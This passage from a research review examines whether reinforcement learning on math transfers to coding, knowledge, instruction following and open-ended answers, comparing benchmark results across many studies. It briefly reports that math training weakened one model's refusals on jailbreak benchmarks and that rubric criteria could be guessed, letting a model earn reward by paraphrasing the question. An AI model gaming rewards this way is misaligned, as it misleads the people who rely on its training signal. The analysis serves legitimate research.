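The disagreement on ACPBench is the easiest to explain. The starting model scored 54.3 in the Berkeley tests but 10.7 in the earlier study, while the trained models scored almost the same, 66.1 and 65.4. Roughly 44 of the 55 points credited to training in the earlier study therefore probably reflect how the starting model was tested. MATH-500 has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. The starting model scored 75.5 in the Berkeley tests and 60.4 in the earlier study, while the trained models scored 87.4 and 87.8.

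Once we allow for this, the two Qwen runs show fairly similar transfer. The Transferability Index formula gives about 20 for the Berkeley scores on the same four reasoning benchmarks, or 16 without ACPBench, compared with 15 for the first study. (One of the four math benchmarks is different, since Berkeley used OMEGA instead of OlympiadBench.) The first run mostly learned more math, and did not transfer much better in proportion to its math gains.

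It is unclear why the shorter run learned so much more. Both runs used GRPO with the same learning rate, 16 attempts per problem and nearly the same length limit, and their starting models scored about the same on AIME 2024, at 13.0 and 14.3. Yet the shorter run reached 55.7 and the longer one 33.1. More training would probably not have closed the gap, since on both curves that the Berkeley team fitted to its run, the AIME score is still below 40 at step 350. Two teams following almost the same recipe got math gains that differed by more than a factor of two, which is a good reason not to read much into a few points of transfer from a single run.

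### Losses on instructions and tools

The disagreement over IFEval and HaluEval is harder to attribute to differences in scoring. The two studies gave the starting model nearly identical HaluEval scores, 35.7 and 35.8, but the score then rose to 40.7 in one run and fell to 29.1 in the other. On IFEval, the model went from 69.2 to 70.0 in the first study and from 66.2 to 59.6 in the second. The training runs themselves must have differed in a way that affected the results.

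The Berkeley team looked at individual answers to see what had gone wrong. One HaluEval question asks whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first, and supplies a false answer for the model to judge. The starting model flagged the answer as false, while the math-trained model accepted it. Both gave a plain yes or no, so format did not cause this error. But the starting model scored 35.8 on the whole benchmark, which is below chance, so the benchmark must also be measuring something other than judgment.

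The ToolUse example shows a different kind of failure. The task was to request five facts about axolotls from a tool. The math-trained model made the same correct call as the starting model but then kept generating text. It requested the tool's output, made up the rest of the conversation and repeated its calls, and the scoring program marked the response wrong. Failing to stop after a correct call is a real defect in an agent, though probably much easier to repair than a loss of understanding.

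Math training also weakened the Qwen model's refusals. Its accuracy fell from 29.4 to 21.0 on WildJailbreak and from 74.0 to 66.3 on WildGuardTest, two benchmarks that measure how a model handles harmful requests. Gemma's scores fell by less than two points on each. The math reward does not penalize weaker refusals, so a developer who trains on math alone would need to test refusals afterwards.

As we might expect, adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's math training raised its CodeContests score to 30.2, from 23.6 with math alone. More surprisingly, it also raised the AIME 2024 score from 33.1 to 46.2 in the same number of steps. Planning improved further, but IFEval and ToolUse fell a little more, so training on a wider range of checkable problems doesn't automatically repair the abilities that math training damages.

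### What Gemma can and can't show

Gemma's scores moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's on many of the tests. Its CodeContests score fell from 24.4 to 21.0 while Qwen's rose, and its ToolUse score rose from 43.3 to 52.6 while Qwen's fell. Gemma got worse on ten of the fourteen benchmarks outside math.

Gemma hardly improved at math, so this result doesn't show that math gains fail to transfer in Gemma. Its AIME 2024 score went from 25.9 to 28.4, its MATH-500 score rose by two points, and its OMEGA score fell slightly. Gemma had less to gain from the same training because Google had already turned it into a chat model, and its math scores before training were higher than those of the raw Qwen model on all four benchmarks.

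Across the three runs in the table, the models that gained more in math also gained more in programming and science. This pattern rests on only three runs, one of which used a different model. It still suggests that a study should report how much math its model learned before drawing conclusions about transfer, because a failed attempt at math training provides little evidence about what successful training would do.

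The results of SFT also depended on the starting model. The Berkeley team trained both models on the same 40,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B. The Qwen model's AIME 2024 score reached 63.0, nearly twice its score after reinforcement learning, and its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 42.4 to 56.1. It still got worse on ten of the fourteen benchmarks outside math, and Gemma got worse on all fourteen. The team suggests that a Qwen model learns more easily from another Qwen model because they solve problems in more similar ways.

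Some of these SFT scores are again suspicious. Both models scored 0.0 on HaluEval and on a science benchmark where they had started at 42.2 and 36.7. A model that gained 14 points on graduate science questions has not lost all its knowledge of science. The team tested the SFT models with written reasoning switched on, so they may have failed to finish or to put the answer where the scoring program looked. The zeros support the claim that off-policy SFT makes models less usable on ordinary tasks, but they are a poor measure of how much the models forgot.

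### Training a small model on one subject at a time

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared math with other subjects as training material. They used GRPO to train three copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, each on 40,000 problems. One copy was trained only on math and another only on code. The third was trained on knowledge questions from many subjects, after the team had used a language model to remove math, code and simple recall questions. Each run made one pass through its problems, in 625 steps, with the same settings.

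The team checked 100 training examples by hand and found that the reward was right for 94% of the math answers, 99% of the programs and 97% of the knowledge answers. Noisy rewards are therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between subjects.

| Benchmark | Start | Math | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
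| HumanEval | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| TabFact (checking claims against tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

Math training raised six of the seven programming scores. It beat code training on LiveCodeBench and HumanEval, where code training lowered the scores. However, code training raised the score on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, from 11.2 to 25.3.

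Hu and colleagues conclude that math training does not carry over to knowledge-based subjects, and their averages support this. The math-trained model gained 3.13 points on math and lost 1.81 on everything else, with each benchmark weighted by the number of answers the model gave. But finance is the only subject with a large loss. Law didn't change, one medical benchmark rose and the other fell, and checking claims against tables improved slightly.

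FinBench scores fell after all three kinds of training, not just math, and fell furthest after training on knowledge questions. MedQA scores also fell in every case. The cause is more likely something common to the three runs, such as the loss of an answering habit that raises FinBench scores, than a poor fit between mathematical habits of thought and finance. If poor fit were the problem, training on knowledge questions should have done better than training on math.

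The knowledge-trained model also did slightly better than the math-trained one on AIME 2024, although its reinforcement learning included no math. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning about knowledge includes the skills needed for structured problems. A simpler possibility is that the model had already learned the math from R1, and that any training with checked answers makes it more likely to finish and give an answer. The much larger math gain in raw Qwen3-14B-Base is harder to explain this way, because that model had not learned to reason at length from R1.

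### Similar reasoning as an explanation

The explanation that Hu and colleagues favour is that transfer depends on how similar the reasoning is. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, carrying out a step or checking. They then compared subjects by how often each type of step occurred. If a type makes up a share p of the steps in one subject and q in another, the Jeffreys divergence is

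divergence = sum over step types of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q).

The measure of difference between two subjects is zero when they use the same mix of steps and grows as the mixes become more different. It is 0.18 for math and code, 0.29 for math and knowledge questions, and 0.69 for code and knowledge questions. This agrees with the finding that training on math helps code more than it helps knowledge.

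The measure predicts results on the knowledge benchmarks less well. Math is much closer to knowledge questions than code is by this measure, so math training should do better than code training there, but the code-trained model scored higher on three of the five benchmarks. A tally of step types also doesn't measure whether the model knows the relevant law or medicine, which may matter more than how it arranges its reasoning.

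*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports more favourable results for math in a comparison of training on math, code, database queries and general questions. Training on math transferred best, improving results in all three other areas, including a gain of 25.9 points on general questions. None of the other subjects helped math much, and training on database queries lowered the math result by 4.0 points. The gain on general questions is so large that some of it may come from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. Knowing how many of the starting model's answers failed on format would help to check this.

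### The Llama run

The training experiments in *Breaking Barriers* mainly use one distilled Qwen model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the math training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, scores rose by 6.47 points on math and by an average of 1.41 points outside math. The gain outside math was statistically significant.

The team nevertheless counts this run as support for its conclusion, because the gap between the gains in math and elsewhere was about the same in both models, at 5.06 points for Llama and 4.94 for Qwen. But the gap doesn't show whether math training helps elsewhere. A model that gains six points in math and one elsewhere has the same gap as one that gains three and loses two, and a developer would much prefer the first. The Llama result shows that math training does not always lower average performance outside math.

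Llama's MedQA score jumped from 20.1 to 53.5, but this isn't strong evidence of better reasoning either. Math training can't have taught the model that much medicine, so it must have known many of the answers already and failed to give them in a form that the scoring accepted. TabFact rose by 11 points, while MBPP fell from 56.1 to 39.5 and LiveCodeBench rose by only half a point. In this model, math training helped performance on some knowledge benchmarks far more than it helped programming, the reverse of the pattern in the distilled Qwen model.

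### How far the studies agree

The most consistent gains were in programming, mainly for Qwen. LiveCodeBench scores rose by 10.9, 5.9 and 2.8 points in the three main Qwen experiments, but by only 0.3 in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama. This fits the hypothesis of Cheng and colleagues from the Guru experiments, if Qwen's pretraining gave it more latent coding skill for math training to bring out. Gemma is a weak test because it learned so little math. Llama is a better one, since its score rose from 4.4 to 8.7 on AIME and from 23.9 to 37.2 on another contest, AMC 2023.

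Math training seems to do little for questions that mostly test factual knowledge. Scores on HEAD-QA, a set of healthcare exam questions, changed by at most 2.6 points in any of the three larger models. The Berkeley team scored HEAD-QA by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, so the model could not lose marks by rambling or putting its answer in the wrong place. However, MC-TACO scores computed the same way changed a lot, and in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma, so this method doesn't remove every effect of the prompt.

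Science falls between the two. GPQA-Diamond questions need calculation as well as knowledge, and both Qwen3-14B runs improved on them, by 15.1 and 4.9 points, while Gemma lost 2.2 points. The Qwen gains are the best evidence in these experiments that math training can help outside math and code, because the two starting scores were almost the same (42.6 and 42.4) and neither was as low as widespread formatting failures would probably produce.

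The gain on CoQA is hard to interpret, even though every study finds it. Math training raised the scores of all three of the larger models by 18 to 42 points. The benchmark compares the words of the model's answer with those of a short reference answer, so every unnecessary word lowers the score. A model that only learned to stop after answering would score much higher without understanding the passage any better. ToolUse also rewards stopping after the answer, but the Qwen model got worse on it, so we can't assume that this model had learned to stop in general.

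Training length may explain some of the remaining conflict. Hu and colleagues trained their model on math for two passes over the data and tested it every 100 steps. Its average score outside math had fallen by 0.31 points after 100 steps, 0.92 after 600 and 1.47 after 1,200, while its gain in math no longer grew steadily after about 1,000. Its FinBench score fell throughout, from 50.0 halfway through the first pass to 46.9 at the end of the second.

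After one pass in that run, the model's MATH-500 score was 72.6, well below the starting model's 84.2, although its other three math scores had risen. The scoring of MATH-500 may have changed between runs, since a model is unlikely to get better at AIME problems and much worse at the easier MATH-500. The MedQA score was above its starting value at every checkpoint, although it had fallen in the team's main run. Finance is thus the only knowledge subject where the loss both persisted across the Qwen runs and grew with training.

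The Berkeley run was 60 steps longer than the one by Huan and colleagues, which could help explain why its scores on IFEval and HaluEval fell. But the five benchmarks that the Berkeley team tracked during training included neither of these. Testing the model on both at steps 140 and 200 of the same run would show whether the extra training caused the drop.

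## Experiments on transfer from math to open-ended answers

Programs could score every test described so far. Open-ended answers are a better test of whether math training improves abilities that nobody can check automatically. In the most careful experiment on this question, by Yin and colleagues, math training made a small model much better at open-ended answers. But training on ordinary chat requests improved the model's math almost as much as math training did, which suggests that much of the apparent transfer has little to do with math.

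### Separating the prompts from the reward

Yin and colleagues varied the prompts separately from the choice of verifier or reward model, whereas most comparisons change both at once. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with four billion parameters, and drew 5,000 prompts from each of three sources. The math prompts were competition problems. The web prompts were questions from many subjects, mostly scientific, with reference answers. The chat prompts were everyday requests, such as one for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong.

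The verifier runs used math or web prompts, and the reward-model runs used all three kinds. The runs differed only in their prompts and reward. Each made 15 passes through its prompts, with one attempt of at most 3,072 tokens per prompt. All runs used PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward.

Two benchmarks measured the quality of open-ended answers. Arena-Hard has 500 demanding prompts and compares the model's answers with GPT-4's. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, compares the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and corrects for their length. On both, another language model picks the better answer, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won.

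| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–26 | HumanEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Math, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 35.1 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 73.7 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

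If we treat the result of chat training as the attainable gain, the share that math training delivered is

share = (score after math training − starting score) ÷ (score after chat training − starting score).

On Arena-Hard this is 37.7 ÷ 52.9, or about 71%. On AlpacaEval 2 it is 25.6 ÷ 56.9, or about 45%.

A verifier that checked only the final answers to math problems raised Arena-Hard by nearly 38 points, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that open-ended gains require a reward model seems too strong. Replacing the verifier with a reward model added only 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 4.4 on AlpacaEval 2 when the prompts were math problems, compared with 7.8 and 12.7 points when they were web prompts. Contest problems leave little room for a better explanation, and a reward model can favour one only when the prompt allows it.

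Training on more checkable problems doesn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web prompts, scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard and 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the math run. With chat prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.8 to 46.4 to 61.2 as the number of prompts went from 1,000 to 3,000 to 5,000, though the larger sets also got more training steps. The score was still rising at 5,000 prompts, so math training's 45% would probably shrink if the chat run were longer.

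### How much of the gain is about math

Transfer from chat to math was stronger. Chat training raised MATH500 scores by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for math training, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Chat training also did slightly better than math training on OlympiadBench. Math training had a clearer advantage on the AIME, where it raised scores by 6.6 points and chat training raised them by 4.0. Both raised HumanEval scores by about 24 points.

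These results weaken the evidence from many of the experiments in the last two sections. If chat training improves programming as much as math training does, a study that trains only on math can't show that the math caused the gain. Much of the reported transfer from math may come from giving a raw base model almost any reinforcement learning with a sensible reward. Training teaches such a model to treat a question as something to answer, work through it and stop.

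Consistent with this explanation, 25.6% of the model's Arena-Hard answers hit the 4,096-token limit before math training, and only 3.2% did afterward. If all the cut-off answers lost and every answer counted equally, eliminating cut-offs alone would raise the score from 26.5 to about 36, an increase equal to a quarter of the gain from math training. The real share may be larger, because Arena-Hard gives clear losses triple weight.

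The math run's score rose quickly and then plateaued, which is also what we would expect if math training mostly taught the model how to give an answer. The run scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval 2 after five passes through the data and only 29.9 after fifteen, while the chat run went from 42.4 to 61.2 over the same period.

The 8B version of the base model is an even clearer case. Before training, it scored 32.9 on HumanEval, far below the smaller version's 58.5, although it was very unlikely to be worse at programming. Its score rose to 87.2 after math training and 90.2 after chat training. On MBPP, 239 of the untrained 8B model's 399 answers had line breaks and tabs written as literal codes. Yin and colleagues had already repaired these answers, which alone raised the score from 9.8 to 43.1.

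Answer format can't explain all of the gains, since most of the MATH500 gain came from fewer reasoning errors. The reward model may also score good reasoning higher, as Yin and colleagues suggest, in which case chat training teaches some reasoning too. On MBPP, math training still beat chat training by 4.7 points on the 4B model and 2.0 on the 8B model. Some of the transfer from math to code may therefore be real, but it is much smaller than the total gain.

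In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei found a similar pattern with a different reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on either 10,000 math prompts or 10,000 open-ended prompts. The reward for open-ended prompts depends on whether keywords from good reference answers appear in the right order, and on small programs that check features of style such as length. Math training raised the average on five open-ended benchmarks from 9.6 to 22.6, and open-ended training raised it to 31.1. Math training raised the average on six math benchmarks from 46.1 to 51.9, and open-ended training raised it to 49.8.

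Jiang and colleagues interpret this as poor generalisation from math and positive transfer to math. But the two shares of what direct training achieved are similar, at 60% from math and 64% to math. The reward must carry some information, because random rewards left the open-ended average at 11.0.

### A control for the general effect

To separate the two explanations, a team could first train a base model on prompts without math, rewarding only complete and readable answers, until its scores stopped rising. The team would then make two copies of the model and train one on math and the other for the same number of steps on the original prompts. Both copies would already have the general effect, so any advantage the math copy showed outside math would be transfer from math.

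Yin and colleagues ran roughly half of this experiment by training the chat-trained 4B model on math with a verifier. Its Arena-Hard score rose by 0.8 points, its HumanEval score fell by 1.8 and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Math training therefore barely improved the open-ended answers of a model that already answered well, and may have harmed them. However, the model's MATH500 score rose by only 1.2 points during math training, so there was little improvement in math to transfer.

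Starting from a finished chat model is another way to remove the general effect. The table compares two base models with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all given the same training.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Start | Math, verifier | Chat, reward model | Math's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
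| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |

Math training raised the Llama model's Arena-Hard score by only 1.2 points. Chat training raised it by 20, so the model had plenty of room to improve. The general effect predicts this result. But the Llama model also learned little math, with MATH500 rising from 43.6 to 46.8, so part of the difference could come from Llama itself. A raw Llama model would have been the natural comparison, but it did not follow instructions reliably enough to use. The math-trained Llama model still beat the chat-trained one by 5.0 points on MBPP, so the small advantage in programming also appears in a model that could already answer questions.

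### Model judges and short answers

The exact shares depend on the judge, which was Qwen2-72B-Instruct for the main results. When Gemini 3.8 Flash rejudged three of the 4B runs, chat training still won, but its lead over math training on Arena-Hard fell from 15.2 points to 7.7. Gemini did not judge the untrained model, so we can't recalculate the 71%. Longer answers don't explain the lead, which was still about 14 points under Qwen after correcting for length and formatting.

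The reward model and the judge may also share biases, because both are language models whose training reflects human preferences. Some of chat training's extra gain may therefore come from fitting those biases rather than from writing better answers. If so, the attainable gain in real quality is smaller than the table suggests, and math training achieved a larger share of it.

The models are also small, and they answered in a single turn without tools or long reasoning. A judge's preference for one answer about hotels over another is weak evidence about research, where an idea can read well and still fail when tested. The experiment shows that math training can improve how a small model answers people, but it doesn't test whether stronger models get better at choosing or carrying out research.

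### Rewarding written criteria

Developers can also reward open-ended work directly. Many teams now use *rubrics*, lists of written criteria such as "the plan tests a competing explanation". A grader model checks the work against each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria met, sometimes weighted. The rubric experiments below began with models that could already follow instructions, so little of their improvement can come from learning to answer a question.

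*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the training reward kept rising, but the model's win rate against the untrained model levelled off between 55% and 65%. Training on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, kept improving the stories on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

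They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps. They also had a frozen copy of the starting model compare attempts in pairs, because saying which of two stories is better is easier than giving each a mark. An attempt's win rate on a criterion is the share of the other attempts it beats, and its reward is

reward = ½ × win rate on the newest criterion + ½ × average win rate on the earlier ones.

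This kept the model improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to those of the starting model 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the same method raised the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for plain rubric rewards. Claude 4.5 Opus, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of direct comparisons but gave them a slightly lower rubric score than the starting model's, 40.0 against 40.8.

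Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) also used rubrics to reward research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They had language models extract a research goal and ten criteria from each of thousands of published papers, then trained a 30B Qwen model to write plans of at most 750 words. A frozen copy of the model graded the plans, and only the grader received the criteria.

Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 machine learning goals, and preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgments. Their average score on a ten-point scale rose only from 7.3 to 7.9. They found the trained model's plans sounder but less feasible, and preferred them on feasibility only 36% of the time. The grader had been poor at detecting wasted effort, so the training did little to discourage it.

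Goel and colleagues also found transfer between fields. A model trained on medical research goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals, as judged by three stronger models. These judges are a rough guide at best, since their agreement with the experts had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After about 120 steps, the plans' scores from the model's own grader kept rising, but their scores from Claude did not.

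A rubric can also be too easy. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets could be guessed from the question, so a model could earn reward by paraphrasing the question. Its new dataset drew each question from a paper's goal and background and the criteria from the paper's methods and experiments, which reduced the guessable share to 3.7%. Training on this dataset, partly by learning from a copy of the model that could see the rubric, raised three Qwen3 models' average scores across five benchmarks by 4.8 to 5.6 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the criteria and scored the results, so some of this gain may reflect its preferences.

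Researchers are also applying this approach to other scientific tasks. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups rubric criteria by the ability they test and trains the weak abilities separately, which raised scores in scientific question answering by up to 7.4 points. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) uses automatically written rubrics to reward models for reproducing published papers.

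Rubric training can improve math too. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model also improved on GSM8K, MATH and two sets of graduate science questions, none of which came from those documents. They attribute this to the rubrics rewarding habits such as precision and justifying each step. This is further evidence that a model can improve at checkable problems without training on them, in this case starting from a chat model.

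### Conflicts between subjects

Math training and open-ended training can also conflict. In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 8,000 prompts each from math, chat and instruction following. The table gives average scores in each domain. The training sequence was instruction following, then chat, then math.

| Training | Math | Chat | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
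| Math only | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat only | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Instructions only | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| All three in sequence | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| CARE-RL | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 |

Here math training lowered the chat score slightly, and chat training lowered the math score. These results seem to conflict with the first table in this section. The starting model may be one reason. The name Qwen3-4B usually refers to the finished chat model, and judging by the Llama run, we would expect little transfer from such a model. But its MATH500 score of 68.4 is close to that of the raw base model. If it was the raw model, transfer from math to chat is less reliable than the first table suggests, since an eight-point gain in math brought no gain in chat. The training also differed, with one pass through the prompts instead of fifteen.

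The order of training mattered most for fiction. When math came last, the model scored 39.8 on a creative writing benchmark, below its starting score of 45.0. When chat came last, it scored 48.1. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, scoring 35.4 with math last and 46.8 with chat last. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, both models did somewhat better when math came last. An average over open-ended tasks can therefore hide these opposite effects.

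The CARE-RL method tries to protect what the model learned earlier. After each stage it records the main directions in which the weights moved. In later stages it splits every update into three parts:

new update = unrelated part + 1.2 × part along earlier directions + 0.2 × part against them.

The method also improves the reward for chat by deciding for each prompt whether to judge the answer as a whole or against a checklist. Adding either the improved chat reward or the method for preventing conflict to ordinary sequential training raised the overall average from 48.3 to about 49.5, and adding both raised it to 50.7.

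*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that math and chat prompts often push the weights in opposing directions, much more in some modules than in others. According to *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the gradients for math and question answering look unrelated over the whole model but consistently conflict or agree within individual modules. Comparing gradients over many layers at once, as the follow-up on Guru's data did, could therefore miss both transfer and interference.

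Studies disagree about how much this reduces performance in practice. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model trained on four domains together did worse in math, chat and instruction following than models trained on each domain separately, with a smaller gap in code. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, with 64 attempts at each, its jointly trained model did better than the math-only model on 16, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. A split of 16 to 11 could easily arise by chance, so the result is better evidence against a large loss than for a gain.

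Mixing math and open-ended prompts lowered most scores only slightly, if at all, in the experiments that started from raw base models. Jiang and colleagues' model, trained on 5,000 prompts of each kind, matched math-only training on math, at 51.9, and came within half a point of open-ended training on open-ended tasks. Yin and colleagues trained on equal numbers of math and chat prompts, with a verifier for the math. Their model scored 81.0 on MATH500, higher than with math training alone, and 76.3 on Arena-Hard, three points lower than with chat training alone. The drop was larger on AlpacaEval 2, from 61.2 with chat training alone to 46.5. Scoring the math prompts with the reward model as well recovered about half of that loss but lowered MATH500 to 78.6.

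## Comparisons of published models with their starting models

Each experiment so far tested a few training recipes. Researchers can also study transfer by testing models that developers have already released, along with their starting models, on the same benchmarks and checking whether the gains match the subjects in the training data. This covers many more recipes, and the only expense is running the benchmarks. But the researchers don't choose how the models differ, and developers rarely change one thing at a time.

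### Training method, size and family

Huan and colleagues' *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* includes a survey of more than 20 open models as well as the controlled experiment described earlier. The survey gives the Transferability Index for 15 tuned models, nine trained with SFT and six with reinforcement learning. On the four benchmarks the team calls non-reasoning (CoQA, MC-TACO, IFEval and HaluEval), the index was negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six reinforcement learning models. Neither model size nor model family separated the results as cleanly. The training method mattered much less on the other reasoning benchmarks, where the index was positive for eight of the nine SFT models and all six reinforcement learning models.

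The benchmark scores are more informative than the index, which is as fragile here as in the controlled experiment. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with reinforcement learning has a non-reasoning index of 76, almost entirely because its CoQA score rose from 0.2 to 0.7. For General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B, the published index is 38.9, but calculating it from the benchmark scores in the same paper gives about −6.

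| Model | Method | Starting model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT | Chat | 12.0 → 56.3 | 80.0 → 47.7 | 64.6 → 0.1 |
| SimpleRL-7B | RL | Raw base | 3.3 → 15.7 | 47.4 → 48.4 | 17.2 → 28.9 |
| LIMO-32B | SFT | Chat | 16.7 → 56.7 | 79.1 → 75.9 | 77.5 → 71.2 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | Raw base | 10.7 → 57.0 | 83.8 → 59.8 | 52.1 → 25.5 |
| General-Reasoner-14B | SFT | Raw base | 13.0 → 35.0 | 69.2 → 31.7 | 35.7 → 10.8 |
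| General-Reasoner-14B | RL | Raw base | 13.0 → 24.4 | 69.2 → 72.0 | 35.7 → 55.7 |

All six reinforcement learning models started from raw base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from chat models, which had higher initial scores and so could drop further. OpenThinker2-7B and SimpleRL-7B ended up with almost the same IFEval score, but OpenThinker2-7B had lost 32 points relative to its starting model, while SimpleRL-7B had gained one. OpenThinker2-7B also improved far more at math, so its training probably changed it more.

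The two 32B models make a fairer comparison because they gained similar amounts on the AIME and started with similar IFEval scores. The SFT model, LIMO-32B, kept its other abilities better. It lost three points on IFEval, while the reinforcement learning model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, lost 24 and got worse on all four non-reasoning benchmarks. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't reliably protect a model's other abilities once the model has learned a lot of math.

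The General-Reasoner pair is the most closely matched, since both versions started from the same base model and trained on questions from the same collection. Performance fell sharply after SFT and rose after reinforcement learning, which supports Huan and colleagues. However, the questions cover subjects such as chemistry and business as well as math, so the pair is better evidence about training methods than about transfer from math.

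### Eighteen models and two averages

Hu and colleagues surveyed published models before running the single-subject experiments described earlier. In April 2025 they collected 466 text-generation models from the sharing site Hugging Face that had at least ten likes and descriptions mentioning reasoning or chain of thought. They used a language model to identify those that might have had reinforcement learning, checked these by hand, and confirmed 31. From the 31 they chose 12 that had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, disclosed their training data and did not start from raw base models. They added larger versions of the chosen models where these existed, and a small coding model trained on very little data, for a total of 18.

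Hu and colleagues tested each published model and its starting model on 16 benchmarks in math, code and knowledge. On average, the models gained 2.87 points on the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.19 points on the others. They conclude that the gains from reinforcement learning don't generalise to arbitrary new subjects.

Both averages depend heavily on a few models with extreme changes. The median change was about +1.7 points in-domain and −2.5 points out-of-domain. Three models changed by more than 20 points in-domain, and the other 15 gained 1.5 points on average. Four changed by more than 20 points out-of-domain, and the other 14 lost 0.3 points on average.

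Some of these extremes look like failures to answer in the expected form. The two largest in-domain gains, 30 and 25 points, were for the 7B and 14B versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner, a model trained on code. Their starting models solved 0.5% and 5.0% of the MBPP programming problems, while the 3B starting model from the same family solved 67.3%. It is very unlikely that the larger models were that much worse at programming. All three starting models have the same names as Qwen's raw base models, despite the selection rule.

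The largest losses are just as odd. For example, Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, trained on math and code, fell from 64.2 to 7.1 on TabFact, far below the roughly 50 that guessing would score.

Larger benchmarks also count for more in these averages, so one can outweigh several small ones. After code training, the 7B Absolute Zero model improved on all four math benchmarks, with GSM8K rising from 11.4 to 80.1. But its out-of-domain result is −23.3, mainly because LegalBench fell from 61.7 to 17.5. The average alone does not show that this model is one of the survey's most dramatic cases of transfer from code to math, or at least of better formatting on math questions.

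### The models trained only on math

Only five of the 18 models had reinforcement learning on math alone.

| Model | Starting model | Change in math | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | +4.3 | −1.3 |
| Open-RS3 | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| OREAL-7B | OREAL-7B-SFT | −0.4 | +8.4 |
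| OREAL-32B | OREAL-32B-SFT | +0.6 | 0.0 |

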